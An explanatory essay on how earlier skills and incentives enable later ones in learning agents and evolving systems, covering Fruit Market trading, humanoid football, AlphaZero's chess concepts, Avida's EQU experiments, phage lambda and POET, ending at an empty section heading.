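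Leibo and colleagues use the term "endogenous challenges" for problems that arise within a group. Their main example is a shared resource that is hard to fence off, such as a pasture or a fishery. Each user gains by taking more, but all of them lose if the resource collapses. One person's restraint is not enough to save it, so a solution has to change many people's behaviour at once. A group can do this by punishing those who take too much.

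Suppose five people can each pay 10 coins into a fund, which doubles the money and shares it equally among all five. If everyone pays, each person gains 10 coins. If one person refuses, that person gains 16 coins and the others gain 6 each.

Suppose each of the four payers spends 1 coin to fine the free rider 2 coins. The fines total 8 coins, so the free rider's gain falls from 16 to 8, and paying would have been better. But a payer who leaves the fining to the others gains 6 coins instead of 5. If two payers do so, the fines total only 4, the free rider gains 12, and refusing to pay is worthwhile again.

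Second-order free riding means leaving the burden of punishment to others. It is possible only once some agents already punish. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes the general problem, which is that providing incentives is itself a public good. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) points out that punishers may also face retaliation, which gives them another reason to leave punishment to others.

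A group can respond by punishing people who fail to punish, but then someone has to take on that burden too. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a society that hires watchmen and must then decide who will watch them. They call it the "no-free lunch" property of social dilemmas, because solving one dilemma creates another. They suggest that this could produce an autocurriculum of growing scope and complexity.

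Several models appear to avoid the regress. In some, punishing takes much less effort than cooperating, so few people are tempted to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues accept that this can happen where misconduct is easy to spot, as with farmland, but not where monitoring takes a lot of effort. In other models, many people punish together, which spreads the burden, but these models leave out the effort of organising them. In a third approach, a person's reputation in one activity affects how others treat them elsewhere. This gives people a reason to contribute, but also to inflate their reputation dishonestly.

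These replies are plausible, but they don't establish that every solution creates a problem as serious as the one it solved. If monitoring takes little effort, the sequence may effectively end after one or two steps. Leibo and colleagues list a formal statement of the property as an open question. They cite a study in which some trained agents learned to sanction others that overused a resource, so there is some evidence for the first step in machine learning. For the next step, they cite evidence that human societies without states have norms against second-order free riding.

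### Farmers who became merchants

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained simulated farmers in Fruit Market, a grid world they built where agents can pick, exchange and eat apples and bananas. Apple Farmers always succeed in picking apples from a ripe tree but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, these chances and rewards are reversed.

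The researchers trained 16 agents, each with its own network, and drew five of each type for every 1,000-step game. An agent can advertise one of 18 offers, such as one apple for two bananas, to others within four squares. If two nearby agents make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically. An agent loses 0.25 points for each square it walks, and if it goes 30 steps without eating, it loses a point at each further step until it eats.

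The agents quickly learned to trade. Apple Farmers picked mostly apples and ate mostly bananas, and Banana Farmers did the opposite. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the farmers settled on trading three apples for three bananas. When apple trees were twice as common, the usual price was three apples for two bananas. Both types would have done better trading at any available price than eating the fruit they picked most easily, so the rewards did not force them to adopt these particular prices.

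The agents' behaviour did not always match economic theory. When Johanson and colleagues multiplied Banana Farmers' reward for eating apples by five, neither the price of apples nor the number picked went up.

The next level needed a map where prices could differ between regions. About nine in ten trees on the left bore apples, about nine in ten on the right bore bananas, and the region between them had an even mix. Agents could trade across the thin walls between regions but couldn't walk through them. Apples became cheap on the left and expensive on the right, so an agent in the middle could buy them on the left and sell them on the right. At first, though, the middle agents sold only fruit they had picked themselves.

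Johanson and colleagues then reduced the number of trees in the middle. With three-quarters or half of the original number, there were still no merchants. With a quarter, five of the eight middle agents began buying the kind of fruit they were good at picking, in order to resell it, although one started only late in training. With a tenth, six of the eight did.

The prices help explain the change. With all the trees in place, a middle agent could turn one banana into at most 2.25 by buying apples on the left and selling them on the right, and many exchanges were at less favourable prices. With a quarter of the trees, the most common prices were three apples for one banana on the left and two apples for three bananas on the right, so an agent could turn one banana into 4.5. Fewer trees also left the middle agents with less fruit of their own to sell.

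The four agents that took up trading early on the quarter-tree map got 43% to 53% of the fruit they specialised in by buying it. The two Apple Farmers among them earned 22% more than the other middle Apple Farmers, and the two Banana Farmers earned 32% more than their counterparts. These comparisons are between pairs of agents in a single population, and nobody assigned the agents to become merchants, so some of the difference may have come from other things the merchants had learned to do better.

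The dependence on earlier trade is much more certain. A merchant has nobody to buy from or sell to unless other agents trade, and it makes no profit unless they trade at different prices in different places. Johanson and colleagues say that merchant behaviour "can only emerge" after trade has created such a price difference. But a price difference was not sufficient, because in a version without walls and with very few trees in the middle, apples had two clearly different prices and no merchants appeared. The agents there already earned more than merchants did on the equivalent map with walls, so it isn't clear that they would have gained from becoming merchants.

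### What trade itself required

Trade also failed to appear in some conditions where it would have been well rewarded. When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty for hunger, the agents made almost no exchanges and their total reward fell, although trading was as valuable as before. They spent much of their time slowly picking the kind of fruit they preferred, and usually ate fruit as soon as they picked it, so they rarely had any to offer. The hunger penalty had given them a reason to carry spare fruit, which they could use to try out the trading actions.

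The researchers tested this explanation by keeping the hunger penalty at zero and preventing farmers from picking their preferred fruit. Trade then appeared, but later than with the penalty. Apparently both habits had hindered trade.

The automatic swap mattered too. In other runs, the agents could only drop fruit on the ground or give it to a neighbour, and they almost completely stopped doing either early in training. Giving away an apple benefits an agent only if the other agent gives something back, and the other agent has no reason to do so unless it will get more fruit later. Each behaviour is worth learning only if the other already exists, so neither can easily come first. The offer system avoids this problem by making both halves of the exchange happen together.

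Payments can help in a similar way. *History Matters* (2026) describes two agents that take turns deciding whether to help each other. After 5,000 training episodes without payments, both refused. When the researchers let them transfer money, each helped at all ten of its turns.

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) later showed that agents can learn to exchange goods without an automatic swap. Four agents gather fruit and greens by day and lose reward at night unless they stay in a small area around a campfire. An agent earns 1 point per step when it eats both foods and 0.1 when it eats only one. For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents returned to the fire each night and ate what they had. They then began to exchange food. Two agents stood a square apart, dropped half a unit each, and changed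 places to pick up what the other had left.

Standing apart gives an agent time to take back its food if its partner tries to cheat. Garbus and Pollack tested this by controlling one agent and making it either grab the other's food or withdraw its own. The partner protected its food in all four trials they examined. But when the researchers acted as outsiders, they stole from seven of the eight pairs.

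In a fifth trial, one agent regularly dropped some greens for a second agent before trading with a third. When the researchers stopped it from dropping the greens, the second agent interfered with the trade. Both the interference and the bribe that prevented it probably depended on agents having already learned to trade, since otherwise there would have been nothing to block.

When Garbus and Pollack reduced the penalty for darkness from 10 to 3 or to 0, agents no longer learned to exchange food in both directions. The lower penalty may have weakened the incentive to trade by making it more attractive to stay out and gather both foods alone. It may also have given agents fewer chances to discover how to trade, because they spent less time next to one another.

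Language-model agents make it easier to isolate the effect of the incentive, because they already know what trading is. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) placed groups of six agents in simulated worlds where they used energy each day and dropped out when it reached zero. The agents could send messages, hold elections and give one another energy. In the one world where they couldn't earn energy, they made no transfers. In the 12 worlds where they could earn it by solving cybersecurity tasks, they made 86 transfers in total, though none in two of those worlds.

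Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds where energy still appeared in the accounts but running out had no consequences. Agents in these worlds made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy mattered, but they continued to compete for the tasks and made 36 promises about who would get them.

The power to assign tasks had a similar effect on promises. In six worlds where an elected agent assigned the work, agents promised access to it ten times and traded votes for access three times. In six other worlds with the same elections, the system assigned the work at random, and agents made no such promises or trades.

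## How one skill makes the next one findable

Agents may never discover a strategy that is well worth learning. In Fruit Market, when there was no hunger penalty, the farmers hardly traded, although trading would have benefited them. Trial and error can strengthen only behaviour that an agent sometimes produces by chance, and the agent's current habits determine which situations it can experiment in.

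A behaviour depends on an earlier skill for its discovery when an agent can find the behaviour by trial and error only once it has that skill. This assumes limited training time, because random actions would eventually produce almost anything. Suppose an agent following its current policy, with some random variation, has a chance p of producing behaviour B in one try. In N tries, it produces B at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is roughly Np when Np is small. B depends on skill A for its discovery if Np is far below 1 without A and well above 1 with it.

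### Twelve choices in a row

Suppose a skill takes 12 choices in a row, each among five options, and only one sequence works. An agent that chooses at random needs 5¹² = 244,140,625 tries on average. If it has time for a million tries, its chance of succeeding is about 0.4%.

If the sequence is divided into three stages of four choices, with a reward for completing each stage, the agent needs 5⁴ = 625 tries on average to find the first stage. If it can then repeat that stage at will, it needs another 625 tries for the second and 625 for the third, or 1,875 in total. Later tries take longer because the agent has to go through the earlier stages again, but the total is still only 15,000 single choices, compared with about 2.9 billion without stages.

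The smaller figure assumes, among other things, that every stage earns a reward. If the second stage earns nothing, the agent has to find the last eight choices in one go, and the total rises to 625 + 5⁸ = 391,250. When learning agents compete, a stage can earn its reward by beating the opponents' current behaviour, so incentives partly determine which stages exist.

A separate reward for each stage isn't always necessary. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved that models like those behind chatbots can efficiently learn some multi-step tasks from a reward for the final answer alone. This works when getting an intermediate step right gives a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse combination of steps. The advantage is tiny in the 12-choice example, where an agent that gets the first four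 choices right and guesses the rest has only a 1 in 390,625 chance of succeeding.

The agent also has to retain what it has learned. If it succeeds at each stage it has already learned only half the time, it needs 625 + 1,250 + 2,500 = 4,375 tries. This is still manageable, but an agent could forget a stage altogether if its opponents changed and the stage stopped earning a reward.

The stages must also be short enough. Twelve choices divided into stages of eight, two and two take 390,675 tries, nearly all on the longest stage. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in networks rewarded only for a correct final answer. They gave a small network the ability to perform each step and trained it only to chain steps together. It could learn short chains, but beyond a critical length the learning signal from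 near-random attempts became exponentially weak. Training on a mixture of lengths overcame this if each was only modestly longer than the last, because success on one made the next learnable. When the lengths were far apart, performance stalled for long periods and then jumped. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of varying digit lengths.

The number of choices is only a rough guide to difficulty. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that structure mattered more than size in Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Models learned problems most easily when they split into balanced sub-problems. Most physical tasks also have many solutions. If 1,000 of the possible 12-choice sequences worked, random search would need only about 244,000 tries.

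Finally, each stage has to lead towards the finished behaviour. An agent may instead learn something that earns one stage's reward but makes the next stage harder to reach.

### What an earlier skill can contribute

The later behaviour may contain the earlier skill as a component. A footballer that can already run and kick only has to discover when to combine the two to shoot on the run. In the arithmetic above, the agent has turned four uncertain choices into a single reliable one.

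An earlier skill can also take the agent into situations where it can discover a new behaviour, even one that doesn't include that skill. A chess player who keeps giving pieces away rarely reaches a balanced endgame, so gets little practice at winning one.

A neural network can also reuse its internal representations, the patterns of activity it computes from what it observes. If a chess network has learned to compute which squares each piece can reach, it can use that information to estimate whether a king is safe. This kind of reuse is the hardest to detect by watching the agent, because the agent doesn't have to repeat any earlier behaviour.

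### Wrestlers that first had to stand

In the games that Bansal and colleagues built, winning by accident was almost impossible. In one, a form of sumo, two simulated humanoids, each with 17 motorised joints, tried to knock each other down or push each other out of the ring. The winner received +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both received −1,000 for a draw. Another was a penalty shoot-out, in which a kicker that moved its joints at random would fall over long before it could get the ball past a defender.

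The researchers therefore added a temporary reward for basic movement, such as standing up or approaching the ball. At time t, an agent received

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ) · 1[t = T] · R,

where sₜ is the movement reward, R is the reward for the result of the match, and 1[t = T] equals 1 at the final step T and 0 before it. The weight αₜ fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for the shoot-out. The agents typically received the movement reward for only 10–15% of training. Bansal and colleagues describe it as crucial, because without it the agents couldn't find the reward for winning.

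Agents that kept the movement reward throughout training lost to those that had it removed partway through. The reward helped agents get started, but keeping it stopped them from progressing past the first stage. The sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. Kickers carried the ball towards the goal with their bodies, and defenders stayed upright without learning to defend.

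When the researchers fully randomised the starting positions of the ball and players from the beginning of training, the agents never learned to kick. With fixed positions, they learned a kick that worked for only one position of the ball. Starting with a little variation and gradually adding more solved both problems. In hide-and-seek, more varied layouts helped agents reach later levels, but too much variation early on can give an unskilled agent too many situations to learn at once.

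Balance learned against an opponent seems to be reusable in other tasks. Bansal and colleagues exposed one of the wrestlers to simulated wind and compared it with a humanoid trained alone to walk. At the weakest force, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, and the walker for 179. At the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The comparison somewhat favours the wrestler, though, because it had practised holding its ground while the walker had practised moving forward.

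### From running to passing

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained teams of two to play football using bodies with 56 independently controlled joint movements. They first used an hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement to train a controller that turned general intentions into realistic motion. They then trained separate agents on four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Finally, populations of 16 players competed in full matches for 80 billion simulated steps, which took six weeks.

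The players received rewards for scoring, moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal, but not for passing. Individual skills came before teamwork. After six hours, players could get up from 80% of their falls, and running speed and ball control improved rapidly over the first 1.5 billion steps. During this period, teammates increasingly crowded around the ball. Later they spread out, and by the end 6% of touches were passes, about 40% of which travelled more than 10 metres.

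Liu and colleagues also moved one object at a time and measured how much a player's choice of actions changed. Moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate after about five hours of training, but less than five times as much by the end.

This order could reflect either kind of dependence, because better movement made passing both easier to discover and more rewarding. A player that can't control the ball is unlikely to discover passing, and a pass is worth little if the teammate receiving it can't run or shoot.

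To test what the drills contributed, Liu and colleagues trained three populations without them but kept the motion controller and the rewards for approaching the ball and moving it forward. In two of the three, players rolled across the pitch instead of running. In the third, they ran but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. These habits moved the ball and so earned some reward, but they made it harder to learn to play well.

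The result supports discovery dependence, but throughout the matches, training also penalised players for straying too far from the behaviour they had learned in the drills. This discouraged rolling more in players with drill training than in those without it, which may explain some of the difference. A cleaner test would start players with the drill skills and then train them without the penalty.

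Players that had learned movement skills still needed intermediate rewards. When Liu and colleagues kept the drills but rewarded players only for goals scored and conceded, the players learned to score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall. Players given extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and spreading out performed worse overall than those with the simpler rewards, and sent the ball towards the goal about 30% more slowly.

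The robotics company Skild AI reported a similar progression from a much simpler objective in *Physical Self-Play*, an announcement published in September 2026. It said a simulated humanoid learned football by playing recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. The humanoid could barely walk in its first few simulated months. It later learned to get up after a fall, and eventually to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. The company trained the policy for 140 years of simulated play, then transferred it to a physical robot.

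This is Skild AI's own account, and it includes no comparison runs or measurements of when each skill appeared. The policy also started from a model trained on human videos, remote-controlled robots and simulations. Liu and colleagues' players had needed drills and extra rewards as well as a reward for goals. Skild AI's earlier training may have partly replaced those, but the announcement includes no test of this.

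### What AlphaZero learned first

Researchers can look for one skill's dependence on another inside the neural network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations, and the network learns to imitate the moves the search ranks highest.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues saved copies of the network at intervals across a million training steps. They showed each copy positions from human games and trained simple models, called probes, to predict chess concepts from the network's internal activity. If a probe is accurate, that activity contains information about the concept in an easily readable form. They also tested how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who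 was winning.

Material, roughly the total value of each side's pieces, began to influence that estimate after about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so from about 32,000. The network adopted standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps and refined them for hundreds of thousands more. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but the details of play varied more. In reply to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs strongly favoured the Berlin defence and the other two favoured a different move.

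A plausible reason players learn openings after material is that a good opening usually gives only a small advantage, and a player that goes on to give away its queen will probably lose anyway. Game results reveal more about openings once the player stops making such mistakes.

Former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik examined games between saved versions of AlphaZero before he saw the researchers' measurements. He found that the version from 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp. The main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which bring results within a few moves, before positional play, which takes longer.

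McGrath and colleagues suggest that search could explain this. Early in training, the network gives every move a similar probability, so the search is divided among many moves and can't look far ahead. As the network learns to give bad moves a lower probability, the search reaches deeper positions and can find things it couldn't find before. For the first move of the game, the network started with 20 equally likely options and narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven or eight. As a rough illustration, 800 simulated continuations could cover every possibility just over two moves deep with 20 options per move, and about three and a half moves deep with seven.

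The evidence that tactics came first is weak, and McGrath and colleagues call it circumstantial. They had the version from 64,000 training steps play the version from 32,000 in tactical and positional openings. The later version was stronger by 365 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, in the tactical openings and by 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123 points. Tactical play improved slightly more in both periods, but this doesn't establish that it developed first.

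The order in which the network learned the concepts doesn't prove dependence either. Material is close to a simple weighted count, so the network may have learned it first because it was easier, as TD-Gammon may have done. McGrath and colleagues also note that their probes measure correlation and can't establish causation.

Research on the board game Hex gives a reason to doubt that concepts always build on one another. Players take turns filling cells and try to connect opposite edges of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied 21 saved versions of an AlphaZero agent on a 9 × 9 board and found that simple and complex concepts developed largely in parallel. The network's representation of which cells are neighbours improved only after the agent had begun to do better on tests of patterns for connecting cells, even though using those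 patterns would seem to require knowing the neighbours first.

### Teaching the parts separately

Recent experiments with language models come closer to isolating discovery, because researchers can teach or withhold a component skill while keeping the final task and its reward the same. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented biographies and asked questions that required both recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts from a supplied text. For example, a model asked for the occupation of a new magazine editor's business partner might read who the editor is, then recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

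The researchers first used worked examples to teach some models one skill, others both skills separately, and others the combined task. They then trained the models on the combined task with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. Of the models that started with one or both skills, only those with both did well on every kind of test, including questions about relationships that had not appeared in any training question.

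The two skills did not combine automatically. Before reinforcement learning, a model that had learned them separately correctly answered 35% of combined questions that followed a familiar pattern. A model trained on worked examples of the combined task answered 90% of these, but only 18% of questions with unfamiliar relationships. Reinforcement learning barely improved this second model because the worked examples had mostly taught it particular cases, whereas a model that knew the separate skills could find a general way to combine them.

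Researchers disagree about whether knowing the separate skills is enough for a model to learn to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, f and g, separately and then learned through reinforcement learning to compute f(g(x)), a combination they had never seen. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such improvement on chains of three to five algebra problems unless the models had already seen some two-part examples. The results may differ because of how often each model linked two steps correctly before reinforcement learning began, since this training can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

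Other experiments suggest that combining skills has to be learned in its own right. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers removed a third of the component skills from reinforcement learning, along with every problem that used them. The models didn't recover those skills by themselves. Practising the skills in combination carried over well to longer chains, but practising them in isolation did not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them, and likewise found that single operations were not enough.

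### Learners that skip stages

The main objection to discovery dependence is that it may reflect the learner more than the task. The figure of 244 million tries applies to an agent that makes all 12 choices at random. If prior knowledge raises the agent's chance of making each choice correctly from one in five to one in two, it needs 2¹² = 4,096 tries on average. At nine in ten, it needs three or four. The agent can then learn the same task without rewarded stages.

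In robot football, knowledge supplied by people can replace some of the staged learning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, used recordings of human players to train one policy that lets a humanoid robot move, trap, dribble and kick. *SkillX* (2026) describes a robot that learned dribbling, trapping and shooting together, without the usual sequence of training stages. For each skill, the robot's designers supplied examples of suitable movement and a separate critic to judge it. Pretraining also shortened the early search in hide-and-seek.

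Planning can help an agent find a behaviour before its network has learned it. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that AlphaZero's search began to use patterns before the network represented them. But even with a perfect simulator, an agent would need enough computing power to test all 244 million sequences, or some way to rule most of them out. In chess, AlphaZero got better at ruling out moves by learning from earlier games, so its planning also depended on what it had already learned.

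Better exploration can supply the missing stages. An agent that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations may learn to repeat a useful first step even if the task doesn't reward it. But the bonus also rewards useless novelty, as it did with the boxes in hide-and-seek. Choosing where episodes start can be more effective, and in the quadrant game this made later levels much more reliable without changing the rules or the agents' abilities.

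The objection is right that even if one learner needs a certain skill before it can find another, other learners may not. But prior knowledge often supplies the earlier skill instead of making it unnecessary. A robot that dribbles still has to keep its balance, whether it learned to balance from human recordings, in a separate drill or while learning to dribble.

Faster learning alone can't remove incentive dependence. A seeker that already knows how to use a ramp has little use for it until hiders build shelters. To learn which kind of dependence delayed box surfing, researchers could teach seekers the movements for it in advance and leave the ramps unlocked. If the seekers still dragged ramps to the shelters, the difficulty of discovering those movements could not fully explain the delay.

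## Experiments that take a level away

Outside hide-and-seek, researchers have removed an early level, or the reward for it, and checked whether later levels still appeared. These tests give the most direct evidence of whether one level depends on another.

### Why the order of levels isn't enough

When agents learn strategy A before strategy B, the order fits three explanations, as it does with TD-Gammon's early and late concepts. B may need A, A may just be easier, or both may depend on something that improves throughout training, such as control of the body, with B needing more of it.

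In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine language models without removing anything. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text, the models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models (1 would mean identical orders). They usually learned a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after its parts.

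Some of this follows from how the researchers measured learning. They counted a task as learned once the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold. If a model gets each of two parts right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 49% of the time. It will therefore pass a 50% threshold on the parts before it does on the combined task, even if practising the parts did nothing to help it learn the combination. The researchers claim only that they built the dependence into the tasks, not that it exists inside the models.

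An ideal removal test would block A and keep everything else the same, including the reward for B and the amount of training. Researchers would compare how often B appears when A is available and when it is blocked.

These experiments would also need many runs, because the result of a single run can depend on chance. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that evolutionary outcomes may depend on the order in which random mutations appear. If B normally appears in a fraction q of runs, the probability that it appears in none of n runs by chance is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1/4, this is 32% for four runs, 3% for 12 and less than one in a million for 50.

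How researchers block A affects what the test can show. If they remove only the reward for A, agents may still do A by accident. If they remove a skilled opponent, they may also remove the agents' reason to learn B.

### Digital organisms and their stepping stones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues described one of the clearest removal tests in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Each population started as 3,600 copies of one ancestor that could copy itself but do nothing else.

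A program could run faster, and so reproduce faster, by performing logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-digit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

They changed which functions earned extra speed and counted the populations that evolved EQU.

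| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

EQU earned the same bonus in every condition, so the incentive to perform it did not change. The result is therefore evidence of discovery dependence. Too few attempts can't explain it, because the populations rewarded only for EQU tried more variants, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million.

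Rewards for simpler functions helped because natural selection then preserved instructions that EQU could reuse. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 instructions stopped it from performing EQU, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions.

The middle row of the table shows that a function can need some predecessor without needing a particular one. EQU never evolved when none of the eight simpler functions was rewarded. Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for each simpler function alone and for every pair, which makes 8 + 28 = 36 conditions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every condition, so it did not depend on a reward for any particular simpler function, such as AND.

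The simpler functions may still have differed in usefulness, because ten populations per condition are too few to measure a moderate effect of any one function. Across all the conditions, the fall from 46% to 34% was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08), so losing one or two rewards may have made EQU somewhat harder to reach. Lenski and colleagues didn't test removing three to seven rewards, so the minimum number of useful predecessors is unknown.

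Lenski and colleagues also did not prevent programs from performing an unrewarded function, so a population could have evolved it as a side effect of something else and then built on it. As further evidence that no function was essential, they note that each one was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU. But a parent may lack a function that its ancestors had. In the population they studied most closely, a mutation destroyed the simple function NAND one step before EQU appeared. When they reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so the lineage had to lose NAND after benefiting from it earlier.

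### The same software with parasites

In the 2003 experiment, the bonus for EQU didn't depend on what other programs did. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used Avida to study a case where the benefit of a function did depend on other programs. Host programs could obtain food by performing any of the nine functions, and harder functions earned nothing extra. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked.

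The function EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. A host gained nothing from a difficult function until parasites could attack hosts that used easier ones.

Zaman and colleagues also tested whether the parasites had to keep adapting. They took the mixture of parasites from halfway through each original run and kept its composition fixed while new hosts evolved. These hosts evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites could respond. The result was similar when they replayed the parasite changes recorded in an earlier run, so that the parasites changed over time but not in response to the new hosts.

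In the replay condition, hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 in the original runs, so some of the shortfall may have come from having no parasites for part of the run. Extinction is a much less likely explanation when the parasites were frozen, since they died out in only three of 49 populations. A fixed opponent can apparently create some pressure for complex behaviour, though less than an opponent that adapts.

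### A virus that needed its host to change later

Timing mattered in the evolution of phage lambda, a virus that normally infects the bacterium *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In 2012, Justin Meyer and colleagues reported growing the phage and *E. coli* together in 96 populations. In a quarter of them, the phage evolved to attach to a different protein, OmpF.

*Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (Gupta, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes at least four mutations in the phage's J gene, three of which must be specific ones. The phage is very unlikely to get all four at once, so the early ones have to spread for some other reason, such as making infection through LamB more effective.

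Bacteria in these experiments often became resistant through mutations in a gene called *malT*, which made them produce less LamB. Gupta and colleagues reconstructed a population from frozen samples and found that the phage's J gene had changed within a day, before resistant bacteria took over between days 5 and 8. Meyer and colleagues had thought that resistance came first and the phage then responded.

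They then had phage variants compete with one another on each kind of bacterium. The first mutation gave the phage an advantage on the original bacteria but not on resistant ones, while the second did the reverse. Resistance gave the bacteria a clear advantage only against phage that had already improved. Each side's change therefore made the other's next change advantageous.

To test this sequence, the researchers started new populations at different points in it.

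| Phage at the start | Bacteria at the start | Populations where phage evolved to use OmpF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 of 12 |
| Original | Resistant | 0 of 12 |
| One or two mutations away from using OmpF | Resistant | 16 of 24 |

The difference between three and zero is weak evidence on its own. If the type of bacteria made no difference, all three successes would fall in the first group about 11% of the time. The known success rate of one in four strengthens the case, because it gives only a 3% chance of 12 failures in a row. The last row also shows that resistant bacteria held the phage back only when it lacked the earlier mutations.

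Simulations gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues measured how well hundreds of phage variants grew on each kind of bacterium, estimated the missing values and used the results to simulate evolution. Switching from original to resistant bacteria partway through made OmpF use more common than either kind did alone. This happened at all nine switching times they tried, although two of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

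Meyer and colleagues had also found that the phage could no longer evolve the new ability if the bacteria became even more resistant than the *malT* mutations made them. An opponent that improves too early or too much can therefore prevent the next level instead of prompting it.

The phage's use of OmpF depends on more specific predecessors than EQU does in Avida. The phage needs three particular mutations and a fourth that can vary somewhat. The original phage also seems to need time with susceptible bacteria, but phage that already carried most of the mutations did not need it. OmpF use therefore depends on having the mutations, and time with susceptible bacteria is one way to get them.

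### Obstacle courses that led to harder ones

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested stepping stones with neural networks that had no opponents. The agents controlled a simulated two-legged walker on courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. A walker earned points for moving forward and lost 100 points if it fell. It solved a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

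POET is an algorithm that creates courses while it trains walkers to solve them. It starts with one walker on flat ground. When a walker does well on a course, POET can randomly change that course to make new ones, and it keeps those that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers. It trains a separate walker on each of up to 20 courses. It also regularly tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

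The researchers tested whether this process was necessary with three comparisons. They first trained new walkers directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. The highest score across five attempts at each course was 39.6. The walkers typically moved forward, then stopped before a difficult obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. They could have earned more by learning to cross, but small changes in behaviour mostly led to falls.

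In another comparison, the walkers trained on a series of courses that led directly to a chosen target. Each course was the same as the one before or slightly harder. With as much total training as POET had used on the path to its own solution, the walkers often reached the easier targets but failed on the harder ones.

The researchers ran POET three more times without letting walkers move between courses. No walker in these runs solved a course in the hardest category, although walkers in the normal runs did.

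One transfer in POET shows why it can be hard to choose a useful stepping stone in advance. A walker on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Practice on the harder course improved performance on the easier one, but a curriculum that only gets harder would not have allowed the move back.

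The comparison favours POET because Wang and colleagues chose the targets afterwards, from courses that POET had already solved. The direct curriculum might have solved courses that POET never reached, but those wouldn't have counted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a target chosen in advance. The direct curriculum also made obstacles harder at random, so a careful human designer might have done better.

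The experiments show that walkers needed earlier solutions and that not every sequence of easier courses was enough. They don't show which particular course, if any, was essential, because Wang and colleagues never reran POET with individual courses removed.

### Attackers that faced no real defence

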